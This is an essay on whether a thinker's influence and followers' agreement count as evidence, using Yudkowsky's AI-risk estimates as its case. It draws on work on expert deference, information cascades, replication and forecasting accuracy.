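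Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should change beliefs about the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates this with a pilot, Aisha, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where thin air impairs pilots' reasoning without their noticing, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. Some philosophers say she should lose confidence in her answer. Others reply that her gauge readings still support it, and that thin air has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. Some of them say she may believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support this.

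That combination of beliefs may be coherent, but it would be reckless to rely on it when deciding whether to fly out over the Pacific. A newcomer about to choose a career because of an argument she may have misread has a similar reason to take other readers' opinions seriously.

### Outsiders who cannot read the record

The discussion so far assumes that the newcomer has read the thinker's work. Most people who hear of an influential thinker haven't, and they can learn much more from the thinker's influence than someone who has. For them, the approval of careful readers substitutes for the record as well as checking any reading of it they do. A patient who has never opened a medical journal learns a good deal from hearing that other surgeons send their relatives to a certain surgeon, while a colleague who has studied her results for ten years learns very little from it.

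An outsider who reasons this way takes influence as a sign that there are good arguments, and the existence of good arguments as a sign that the conclusion is true. Each step may be sound even when the whole inference fails. Roche's *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* shows this by adapting a card example from another philosopher, Branden Fitelson. Someone draws a card from a full pack and shows it to John only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John has seen the ace of spades, and so has excellent evidence that the card is an ace. But the card is no more likely to be an ace than before, because 2 of the 26 black cards are aces, the same 1 in 13 as in the whole pack.

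Roche shows that the inference is safe if the sign never counts against the conclusion once we know whether the good evidence exists. The card example doesn't meet this condition. If the card isn't the ace of spades, the chance that it is some other ace is 3 in 51, but learning that it is black lowers that to 1 in 25. A trusted colleague's belief that a meeting has moved to 3:30 does meet the condition. Her belief suggests that she has good evidence, perhaps an email that others have missed, and it doesn't make a meeting at 3:30 less likely.

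Influence can break the condition if ideas spread partly because they are dramatic and dramatic ideas are less often true. Suppose that 60 of 100 influential ideas have good arguments behind them, and 40 of 100 obscure ones do. The true ideas are distributed as follows:

| | True, with good arguments | True, without good arguments | True in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 influential ideas | 36 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 40 |
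| 100 obscure ideas | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 44 |

In this made-up world, an outsider would be right to think that influential ideas tend to have better arguments and that ideas with good arguments are more often true. But influential ideas are true slightly less often than other ideas. Whether the real world is like this is an empirical question, and an outsider who can't read the arguments is badly placed to answer it.

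### Judging importance and judging probability

Even the 80% in the invented example is only the chance that the thinker judges importance well. An engineer who closes a bridge for inspection may be right to do so whether the chance of collapse is 2% or 60%. A long career of sensible closures shows that she notices the bridges that need attention, without showing that she can tell a 2% risk from a 60% one. Garfinkel's question about Yudkowsky was about that second ability.

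Good judgement of importance and accurate probabilities would need separate places in the diagram, and evidence about one is evidence about the other only to the extent that they are correlated. Suppose 50% of people who judge importance well also give accurate probabilities, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then going from 50% to 80% confidence that the thinker judges importance well raises the chance that their probabilities are accurate only from 45% to 48%. If the figures were 80% and 20%, the same change would raise it from 50% to 68%. Anyone who cites Yudkowsky's influence as a reason to adopt his probability of doom is assuming something like the second pair of figures.

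## Whether followers' agreement counts as evidence

In the invented example, readers' approval raised the newcomer's confidence only because the readers had checked the thinker's ideas independently. Yudkowsky's defenders make a similar inference when they cite the many able people who now share his worries about AI. How much their agreement supports his view depends on how they reached it.

### Goldman's guru

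Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between rival experts:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer each other
2. agreement from other experts
3. other experts' opinions of their competence, including formal credentials
4. signs of bias or self-interest
5. their track records

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best guide. A thinker with many followers may seem to have strong support, but Goldman denied that a novice should simply count how many people agree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru says the river will flood and a thousand followers repeat it, a listener has no more evidence of a flood than the guru's word alone provides. A rumour likewise becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four heard it from the same source and none of them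 checked it.

Goldman backed this up with likelihood ratios. Once a listener knows that the leader believes a claim, a follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(follower agrees | leader believes it and it is true) ÷ P(follower agrees | leader believes it and it is false)

A follower's agreement is evidence for a claim only if the follower would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A blind follower is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1/1 and the agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. Followers who sometimes disagree can be just as uninformative. Someone who accepts a random 40% of what the leader says has a ratio of 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

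He described two ways this can happen. The follower may reach the belief without the leader's help, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or the follower may listen to the leader's reasons, look for objections the leader never considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. So the agreement of people who first heard about AI risk from Yudkowsky can still add evidence beyond his own opinion, if they were ready to reject what he told them.

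### Ten followers

Suppose a leader makes a claim and ten followers agree with it. A follower who checks the claim independently agrees with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, so each one's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Ten such followers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds don't change if the followers would have agreed with whatever the leader said.

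Real followers are probably a mixture of those who check the claim and those who simply follow the leader. If each follower is equally likely to do either, each agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 when it is false. The ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for one follower and about 12 for ten. The last column of the table is for a listener who gave the claim a 10% chance after hearing the leader but before hearing the followers.

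| How the followers form their opinions | Ratio for one | Ratio for ten | Listener's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All check independently | 2 | 1,024 | 99% |
| Each has an even chance of checking or following | 1.29 | 12 | 58% |
| All follow blindly | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Halving the amount of checking removes well over half of the evidence, because a ratio of 1,024 is ten doublings of the odds and a ratio of 12 is fewer than four. Part of the loss comes from not knowing who checked. If the listener knew that exactly five of the ten had checked, the ratio would be 2⁵, or 32. But when any of the ten might merely have followed, their unanimity is partly a sign that most of them followed.

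In the mixed group, anyone who disagrees must have checked. The ratio for a dissenter is 0.1/0.3, so nine followers who agree and one who doesn't together multiply the odds by only about 3. A listener who hears of ten supporters should therefore ask whether anyone else checked the claim and rejected it.

### Followers with reasons of their own

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that going by the numbers is often a bad idea. But he argues that Goldman's principle about opinions that aren't independent is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is hard to fault for a follower who would agree whether or not the claim was true. But it is doubtful how many real followers are like that, since even people who spread rumours usually drop the ones they find absurd.

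Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with the example of a logic exam. A student who can't solve a problem peeks at the papers of three friends who are about equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. But the student saw Chad copy Beth, so Chad's answer doesn't seem to count.

Lackey responds that whether Chad's agreement counts as evidence depends on how he copied Beth. If he checked her answer before accepting it, the answer has passed a test that Anna's hasn't. If he only considered whether Beth was a good source, his copying is still a sign that he judged her reliable. Lackey calls both cases autonomous dependence and thinks both should carry some weight. She agrees that Chad adds nothing if he would have copied anyone, but she attributes this to his irrationality, not his dependence on Beth.

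Lackey is right that followers of this kind still count, but checking a claim can add much more evidence than vetting the person who made it. A listener might have nothing to go on for a yes-or-no question except the leader's answer, and think the leader is equally likely to be an expert who is right 80% of the time or a guesser who is right half the time. The listener would then give the answer a 65% chance of being right. If a million people have vetted the leader and decided to trust him, the listener may become sure that he is the expert, but that raises confidence in the answer only to 80%. Agreement from people who independently checked the answer itself could raise it well above that.

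Many of Yudkowsky's readers came to trust him because they admired his essays on reasoning or physics. They have vetted him, at least on those subjects. No matter how many such readers there are, their trust justifies giving his estimate of AI risk at most the weight that a generally reliable thinker's opinion deserves.

Barnett defends much of the view that Lackey attacked, using an example in which nobody is irrational. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, while the millions say it is male. An onlooker should still think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all use the same method and it is no more reliable than Dawn's. On Barnett's account, if an onlooker could have predicted with certainty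 that a group would agree, the group's shared belief is no stronger evidence than one member's belief.

The chicken example is more troubling for Yudkowsky's supporters than the guru example, because few of them are slavish followers. Many have worked through his arguments carefully, but some of these also learned from him which questions to ask about an AI system and which answers should reassure them. If that way of thinking is flawed, careful readers who apply it will reproduce the flaw, however many of them there are.

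*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) raises a similar worry about people who test a belief by their own honest reflection. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski had argued that it can be rational to accept an authority's beliefs if you conscientiously judge that they will survive your reflection better than beliefs you work out for yourself. Lackey replies that someone raised among white supremacists could make that judgement too, because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. The more insular a community is, Lackey argues, the more easily its beliefs will pass this test. The point also applies to groups far less objectionable than white supremacists. If an AI researcher's friends, employer and reading all support a view, her saying "I thought hard about it and still agree" is weaker evidence for it.

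Followers can also have a good reason not to check. Lackey discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that people who know an authority is more reliable than they are will make more mistakes if they sometimes overrule it. For example, if a doctor is right 80% of the time and a nurse working alone is right 60% of the time, a nurse who always repeats the doctor's answer will be right 80% of the time. But she is then no use as a second opinion, because a patient who started at even odds stays 80% confident in the doctor's answer and gets no warning when it may be wrong. If the doctor and nurse had judged independently, the patient could be 86% confident in the doctor's answer when the nurse agreed (odds of 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1) and about 73% confident when she disagreed.

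Lackey rejects Raz's argument and prefers to treat experts as advisers whose opinions people weigh against their other evidence. Whichever policy is best for an individual, when many people in a field defer, even if they defer well, their agreement will seem to rest on better reasons than it does.

### How agreement can spread without evidence

A consensus can be almost worthless as evidence even when people have no guru or shared method. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models a line of people who decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. Adopting it is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea. Each person has a private clue with the same chance of being right, say 75%, and sees what everyone earlier chose, but not their clues.

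The first person follows her clue. The second makes the same choice if his clue supports it, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third person will adopt even if her own clue is against it, because two adoptions outweigh one clue. The fourth person realises that the third would have adopted anyway, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. Everyone after him adopts too, regardless of their own clues. If the first two people make different choices, the choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

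In what Bikhchandani and his co-authors call an informational cascade, people copy earlier choices whatever their own clues suggest. In their model, when each person's clue is 75% accurate, the group settles on the right choice about 81% of the time and the wrong one about 19%. A hundred people who pooled their clues would almost never be wrong. Even if the clues are barely better than guesses, the chance that a cascade starts within the first ten people is more than 99.9%.

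A well-informed leader can make matters worse. If the first person's clue is 76% accurate and everyone else's is 75% accurate, the second person should always copy the first, and so should everyone after. They are then all right 76% of the time instead of 81%, because their choices reflect only one person's information. Even if a thousand people agreed, their agreement would be no more evidence than the leader's choice alone, although each of them had behaved sensibly.

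The same lack of information makes cascades easy to break. In the model, one public clue slightly weaker than a private one can be enough to make people use their own clues again. If the public receives an average of one clue for every thousand people in the line, the chance that the group ends up on the right choice rises from 81% to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers as a possible real case. A new hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, and the share of growers using it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it was 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. This may not have been a cascade, since the villagers could have learned how the hybrid tasted simply by eating it.

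The model applies best where people see what others do but not why, whereas writers on AI risk publish their reasons. Some also publish probabilities, which reveal more than a choice to join or stay out. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of research, notes that observing others can also combine people's information efficiently. But a student who knows only that several brilliant friends have left good jobs to work on AI safety is much like the third person in the line. Garfinkel had this sort of process in mind when he worried, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that people were deferring to Yudkowsky partly through "deference cascades".

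In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied how other people's choices affect which songs people download. They built a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors couldn't see what others had downloaded. The researchers assigned the rest at random to eight groups, in which visitors could see how many times earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. All eight groups began with the same songs and no downloads.

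A song called "Lockdown" came first in one group and 40th in another, so popularity did not simply measure quality. Among visitors who chose without seeing download counts, it ranked 26th. The songs those visitors liked best rarely did badly in the eight groups, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

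Luck probably matters less for thinkers than for songs, because people who change careers over an argument have more reason to examine it first than people downloading a free song. But a visitor to the group where "Lockdown" ranked first couldn't know that it had done badly elsewhere, and nobody can rerun the last twenty years to see whether Yudkowsky's ideas would catch on again. His large following is decent evidence that his work isn't terrible, but much weaker evidence that he is better than other good writers who found fewer readers.

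### Who stays to be counted

A field's opinions can also change because its membership does. Imagine a hundred researchers, half of whom accept the founder's view. Each year 5% of the believers leave, along with 20% of the doubters, who find the work less worthwhile. Nobody joins or changes their mind. After ten years about 30 believers and 5 doubters remain, so support for the founder's view has risen from 50% to about 85%.

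Selection at the point of entry can have an even stronger effect. Suppose a thousand people read an argument that will persuade 200 of them if it is sound and 100 if it isn't. Only those who are persuaded enter the field, so everyone in it agrees either way. The share of all readers who were persuaded would be more informative, but nobody knows how many people read Yudkowsky's essays and didn't enter the field. Not all of those people were dissenters, since some will have agreed with him but had other plans, and others will have stopped after a page.

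Selection also affects which arguments get written down. Someone who thinks a subject is silly is unlikely to spend five years writing a careful rebuttal, so believers tend to have the more developed case even if they are wrong. Goldman worried about biases that affect an entire discipline, including the temptation to exaggerate evidence to attract funding. Novices find such biases hard to detect because the other experts they might consult share them.

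Garfinkel recommended relying on the average view among people who have studied the subject, but acknowledged that selection distorts this too. Their estimates may also not be independent. If twenty people hear that a famous thinker puts the risk at 95%, and each discounts this heavily because he seems excitable, they may all arrive at about 10%. Their agreement would look like a moderate consensus, although all twenty started from the same man's opinion.

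### Organisations founded by people Yudkowsky influenced

Yudkowsky has influenced several organisations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became concerned about AI after reading his essays, then co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Buck Shlegeris worked at MIRI before leading Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

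These organisations are not separate pieces of evidence that Yudkowsky is right. Tallinn's change of mind deserves weight, because he was an able outsider who had made his name in something else, but it is still one piece of evidence even though he helped to found two organisations. The people they later hired each add less evidence than an independent supporter would, because charities tend to recruit staff who already believe in the cause. If a few donors pay for most of the organisations in a field, the number of organisations may mostly reflect how those donors like to divide their money.

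People can be influenced by a thinker without agreeing with him, as OpenAI's founders were by Yudkowsky. They shared his belief that artificial general intelligence was possible and enormously important, then set out to build it, which he considers likely to kill everyone. Altman's tribute is good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, but it can't support a near-certain estimate of doom that the founders plainly didn't act on.

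Gwern Branwen points out that the field might not exist without Yudkowsky. This makes it harder for Yudkowsky's supporters to cite the field's agreement as evidence, because the more of the field he is responsible for, the fewer of its members can confirm his views independently.

### What independent agreement would look like

The most valuable supporters would be people who reached the same view independently. Martin Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre with Tallinn, had published a book about threats to civilisation in 2003, though it focused more on biotechnology than on AI. Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed in 2023 after decades of building neural networks, partly because he had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains do. Arguments about AI risk had been circulating for years by then, so his view wasn't entirely independent of Yudkowsky's, but he brought knowledge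 that he hadn't learned from Yudkowsky. His estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking control supports the view that the danger is serious, but gives little support to a figure near 100%.

Opponents who change their minds also provide evidence. Suppose an admirer would endorse a thinker's next claim 95% of the time if it was true and 85% of the time if it was false, while a critic would do so 10% and 2% of the time. The admirer's endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.1 and the critic's by 5, so one critic's endorsement is stronger evidence than fourteen admirers'. Critics who remain unconvinced also count, though people tend to hear only about the converts. If one critic in a group of ten endorses the claim and nine do not, the combined ratio falls from 5 to about 2.3.

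Agreement is also better evidence when the person agreeing has nothing to gain from it. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, a safety researcher's salary may depend on the risk being large, while an AI company would usually like regulators to think it manageable. Agreement from a statistician or historian with no connection to either would be better evidence, though it may be hard to persuade one to spend the time.

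Robin Hanson has suggested a way to tell whether a field's change of opinion is informative. He would privately survey people who had entered the field and formed their views before the change, asking whether they now thought the evidence favored the newly popular position. The survey would have to be private so that nobody worried about their reputation, and it would have to ask about the evidence because people often move into fashionable topics without believing in them. If these people tended to approve even when the evidence was weak and complicated, Hanson would take that as a weak sign that evidence had moved opinion.

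Hanson hasn't carried out such a survey. From his own observation, he thinks early arrivals usually do approve when the new evidence is strong and clear, meaning that it substantially favours one view and that people at the edge of the field, such as students and reporters, can understand it. When the evidence is many weak and complicated considerations, he has seen little relation between the views it supports and the views that become popular. He suspects that many of those changes in opinion are close to random, and that new positions spread mainly because they seem plausible to people who know little about the subject.

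This is only Hanson's impression, and he has argued against Yudkowsky about AI since at least 2008. But his distinction helps in judging Ngo's point that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views. Anyone can see that AI systems have become far more capable, so the growing belief that very powerful AI is possible is the kind of change Hanson would trust. The claim that such systems will almost certainly kill everyone still depends on long chains of argument that few outsiders can assess, and more people could come to accept it without any new evidence for it.

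## Whether influential and early thinkers predict better

How much a newcomer can learn from a thinker's influence depends on how often people with good judgment become influential compared with people with bad judgment. Researchers can measure part of this by checking whether senior, famous or widely cited people are right more often than others. Most such comparisons were not designed to study deference, and they used questions that were much easier to score than the chance of human extinction.

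### Academic rank and citations

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment on motivation. Online workers had ten minutes to score points by alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys, and each group had a different incentive, such as a small payment per hundred points or a donation to charity. The experts saw how three groups had scored and then predicted the average scores of 15 others.

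The experts' accuracy did not correlate with their citations, academic rank, field or experience with this kind of experiment. As a group they came closer to the true scores than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from most to least effective. Effort, confidence and accuracy on other forecasts were somewhat better predictors of a person's accuracy. So someone's accuracy on the first fourteen groups would have been a better guide than their publications to whether to trust their forecast for the fifteenth.

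The average of the experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual experts, because guesses that were too high partly cancelled out guesses that were too low. This supports Garfinkel's advice to rely on the average view of informed people. However, the experts in this study had little chance to copy one another, unlike people who estimate the risk from AI.

A finding of no correlation among 208 people has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way, so citations could still matter slightly. Nearly all the experts also had research training and knew the relevant literature, so the result may not hold for a more varied group. Citations might help someone distinguish a professor from a crank even if they don't help in choosing between two professors. Similarly, entrance scores may predict grades poorly among students a university has already admitted and still be useful for deciding whom to admit.

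Predicting how people will perform on a ten-minute key-pressing task is also very different from predicting the future of technology. DellaVigna and Pope later varied the same task to see whether experts could predict which results would survive the changes. According to Chicago Booth's *Why experts are often bad at predicting test results*, the results were generally trustworthy but the experts' predictions were not. If experts struggle to predict how a result will carry over to a slightly different version of the same task, there is little reason to expect eminence to help much with harder questions.

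### Fame and political forecasts

The best-known evidence about fame comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and followed their predictions for almost 20 years. A typical question, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and participants rated how likely each one was. On average they did little better than random guessing. A post from Marquette University Law School quotes Tetlock as writing that doctorates, professions, years of experience and access to classified information made virtually no difference.

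CNNMoney's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reported that the more famous the expert, the worse the performance. Popular accounts of the book usually give the direction of this relationship but not its size, so it could be modest. Some also describe fame as the only thing that consistently separated good forecasters from bad ones. But Tetlock himself stressed that "foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas and are more comfortable with uncertainty, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

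The two findings probably have a common explanation. Producers and reporters want guests who tell a clear, confident story, and hedgehogs do. Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention. If thinking style explains the whole link between fame and accuracy, a reader who already knows how an expert thinks can ignore the expert's fame.

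Selection could produce the same pattern even if entertaining people are just as accurate as dull ones. Suppose 400 people want to be pundits, with 100 in each combination of accurate or inaccurate and entertaining or dull. If only the inaccurate, dull people fail to find work, every dull pundit is accurate but only half of the entertaining ones are. If broadcasters then make the entertaining pundits famous, the famous pundits will be less accurate than the rest, even though being entertaining was unrelated to accuracy among the original 400. Tetlock studied working pundits and advisers, so some of his result may come from this kind of selection. The result can still help a viewer choose between pundits, but it doesn't show that fame makes people worse at forecasting.

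The study also gave participants little incentive to be accurate. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) recounts that professionals were so wary of taking part that Tetlock had to promise them anonymity, so a careless forecast could not hurt their public reputations. The same article contrasts this with the tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, in which rival teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. Forecasters who did well tended to keep doing well. A review of Tetlock's later work on the blog Slate Star Codex reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and says that about 70% of the "superforecasters", the top performers, kept that status in the second year. Past accuracy is therefore a much better reason to defer to someone than fame is, at least on questions that resolve within a year or so.

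Media fame is a rather poor measure of the influence that Yudkowsky's defenders had in mind. They meant his effect on researchers who read his work and changed careers, which is closer to the recognition by other experts that Anderson ranked highest. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at posing insightful questions and imagining possible futures, though not at forecasting. Ngo wanted people to use original thinkers in much the same way.

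### Citations and findings that fail

Citations come closer to measuring influence on other researchers, and scientists can sometimes repeat an experiment to check whether a much-cited finding is true. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading journals in psychology and economics and from *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the papers failed to replicate, meaning that the new experiment didn't produce a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

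By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations each than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap seemed largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. It did not close after the replications came out, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. If a journal published dull findings only when they had at least a 70% chance of being true, but accepted exciting ones at 40%, and readers cited the exciting papers more, its most influential papers would also be its least reliable. The study can't confirm this explanation, because nobody observed the reviewers' reasoning. Still, influential papers could be less reliable for this reason without anyone being dishonest, and an idea as dramatic as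 human extinction might benefit from the same leniency.

Other researchers have found different patterns:

- *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations in psychology do not predict replicability in either direction.
- Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated that a published failure was associated with an average fall of 14% in later citations over 14 years. Scientists may therefore react to failures, but slowly and not by much.
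- *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found an advantage of about 30% for reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020. Here a researcher can rerun someone else's model on a computer and build on it directly.

The biology result fits the argument that influence is better evidence when the people who make a thinker influential would notice a mistake. A psychologist who cites a striking experiment in the first paragraph of an article loses nothing if the experiment's result was a fluke.

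The newest replication results make the earlier comparison harder to interpret. In April 2026 the SCORE project published *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, which covered 274 claims from 164 papers. About 55% of the claims replicated, as did about 49% of the papers after adjusting for those with several claims. According to *Science*'s news report, *Across the social sciences, half of research doesn't replicate* (2026), there was no reliable way to tell in advance which papers would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had relied on earlier evidence that experts could predict this well, and asked why reviewers published results that their colleagues doubted. If experts can't generally spot the weak papers, the reviewers may have missed them.

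It is also unclear how many of the failures are real. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the SCORE data and concluded that one original study and one replication often don't provide enough information to tell whether the replication succeeded. Between 59 and 81% of the pairs showed evidence of some effect, depending on the method used to combine the two studies and allow for bias in the original. Some of the 40 failed papers in the citation study may therefore have described real effects. Random mistakes of this kind would normally hide a citation gap rather than create one, so they don't refute Serra-Garcia and Gneezy. But with only 80 papers and conflicting results elsewhere, the safest conclusion is that a high citation count is weak evidence about whether a social science finding is true.

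### Forecasters who call the rare event

A pioneer's reputation often rests on one or two unusual predictions that came true. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*.

The newspaper regularly asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction, according to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). The people who correctly predicted extreme outcomes most often were not the most accurate overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions had six, but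 missed by 41.5% on average across all forecasts, compared with 17.4% for everyone else, according to Denrell's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013).

In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that people who consider all the available information rarely predict extreme events, because such events are rare. People who overreact to a signal predict them often and are occasionally right.

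In an invented example, a market crashes in 50 years out of 1,000. A warning sign appears before 40 of the crashes, but also in 190 of the 950 quiet years. When the sign appears, the chance of a crash is 40 out of 230, or about 17%. A careful forecaster says 17% in those years, and so never predicts that a crash will probably happen. A second forecaster says 90%. When there is no sign, both correctly say about 1%.

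| Forecaster | Crashes called, out of 50 | False alarms | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 17% when the sign appears | 0 | 0 | 0.043 |
| Says 90% when the sign appears | 40 | 190 | 0.164 |
| Ignores the sign and always says 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.048 |

The second forecaster predicted four out of five crashes and the careful one predicted none, but the second has by far the highest, and therefore worst, score. Even someone who ignored the evidence and forecast the average crash rate every year would have been much more accurate. After a crash, however, journalists looking for someone who predicted it will find the second forecaster.

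*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that judging forecasters only on extreme events is bound to discredit skilful ones when the evidence available beforehand is weak. For example, if a critic counts only the years with crashes, a forecaster who predicts a crash every year gets the best score.

Sometimes the person who predicted a crash did know more. Suppose that among 100 forecasters, 85 are careful and have only the weak sign, 10 overreact to it, and 5 have a much better sign, which also appears before 80% of crashes but in only 1% of quiet years. About 8 of the overreactors and 4 of the well-informed forecasters will predict a given crash. Someone who predicted it therefore has a one in three chance of being well informed, up from one in twenty. The correct prediction is good evidence of insight, although the forecaster is still more likely to be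 an overreactor.

Over ten quiet years, a well-informed forecaster has a 90% chance of raising no false alarm, compared with 11% for an overreactor. If the person who called the crash raised no false alarms in those years, the chance that they are well informed rises from 33% to about 81%. It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone kept a list of the predictions that failed.

Tetlock found something similar among political experts. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, but that foxes' predictions were clearly more accurate on average. The interviewer added that people tend to forget the hedgehogs' wrong predictions.

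Denrell and Fang's figures come from three fairly calm years and one group of economists, and the comparison of 41.5% with 17.4% concerns a single analyst. The outcomes they called extreme were extreme only relative to the average forecast. Their study supports caution about someone whose reputation depends on a famous correct prediction, but it doesn't show that most people who make unusual predictions have poor judgment.

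### When early success brings more success

One lucky prediction can also start a career by bringing the forecaster invitations, better data and talented colleagues, which improve the chances of later success. Denrell and Liu (2012) studied this kind of feedback in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Denrell's summary is that when success makes further success more likely, the highest performers may not have the highest expected skill, because an extreme performance is a sign that the feedback was strong.

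Suppose half the people in a field are able and have a 60% chance of succeeding at a task, while the others have a 40% chance. Everyone does five tasks. In half of the workplaces, earlier results don't affect later ones. In the rest, people who succeed at the first task get so much help that they succeed at all the others, and people who fail the first task fail all the others too. An onlooker doesn't know which kind of workplace anyone is in.

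About 62% of the people with five successes out of five are able, compared with 77% of those with four out of five. The slightly less successful group has a larger share of able people because four successes and one failure can happen only where each task is a fresh start, and succeeding four times there takes some ability. Most of the perfect records come from workplaces where the first success guaranteed the rest.

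Thinkers' reputations plausibly work in both ways. Like the songs in Salganik's experiment, an essay that many people recommend will get more readers, who can recommend it in turn. If so, a newcomer can't assume that a very famous thinker has better judgement than a moderately famous one. But we can't tell from the model how strong the feedback is in any real field, and with weaker feedback the person with the perfect record would again be the better choice.

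Rewarding early success can be reasonable. In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) analyse an organisation that wants to promote the abler of two people but can measure their performance only roughly. Even when luck affects performance far more than differences in ability do, the best selection process favours whoever does well early, so early luck has a lasting effect. A field could therefore promote its founders for good reasons and still end up with leaders who owe much of their position to chance.

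### Hits, misses and attempts

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who has studied the careers of composers, scientists and inventors, gives originators a better defence. In a 1977 study of ten classical composers, he found that they wrote the most failures in the same periods as they wrote the most successes. He later called this the equal-odds rule, meaning that hits increase with attempts while the proportion of hits stays roughly constant. He liked to quote W. H. Auden's remark that a major poet will probably write more bad poems than a minor one.

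If one idea in ten succeeds, someone who publishes a hundred will have about ten successes and ninety failures, while someone who publishes ten will have about one success and nine failures. A critic who counts only failures will find ten times as many for the first person, even though both have the same success rate. This supports Ngo's remark that a mixed record is unavoidable in new fields. Readers can learn little from a list of someone's mistakes unless they also know how many claims that person made.

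But the rule gives no reason to trust the prolific thinker's next idea more than anyone else's, since an idea has a one in ten chance of success whichever of the two people proposes it. People should give the prolific thinker more attention because that person will probably produce more good ideas, but they should still check each idea.

Later research suggests that people do differ in their success rates. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues analysed thousands of scientific careers and found that a scientist's most-cited paper could come at any point in the sequence of their publications, much as equal odds would predict. They also found that some scientists got more citations per paper than others throughout their careers. A strong record therefore predicts later hits to some extent. In this research, though, a hit is a paper that people cite or a piece that orchestras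 perform. Success of this kind is itself a form of influence, so it can't show that influential people have more accurate beliefs.

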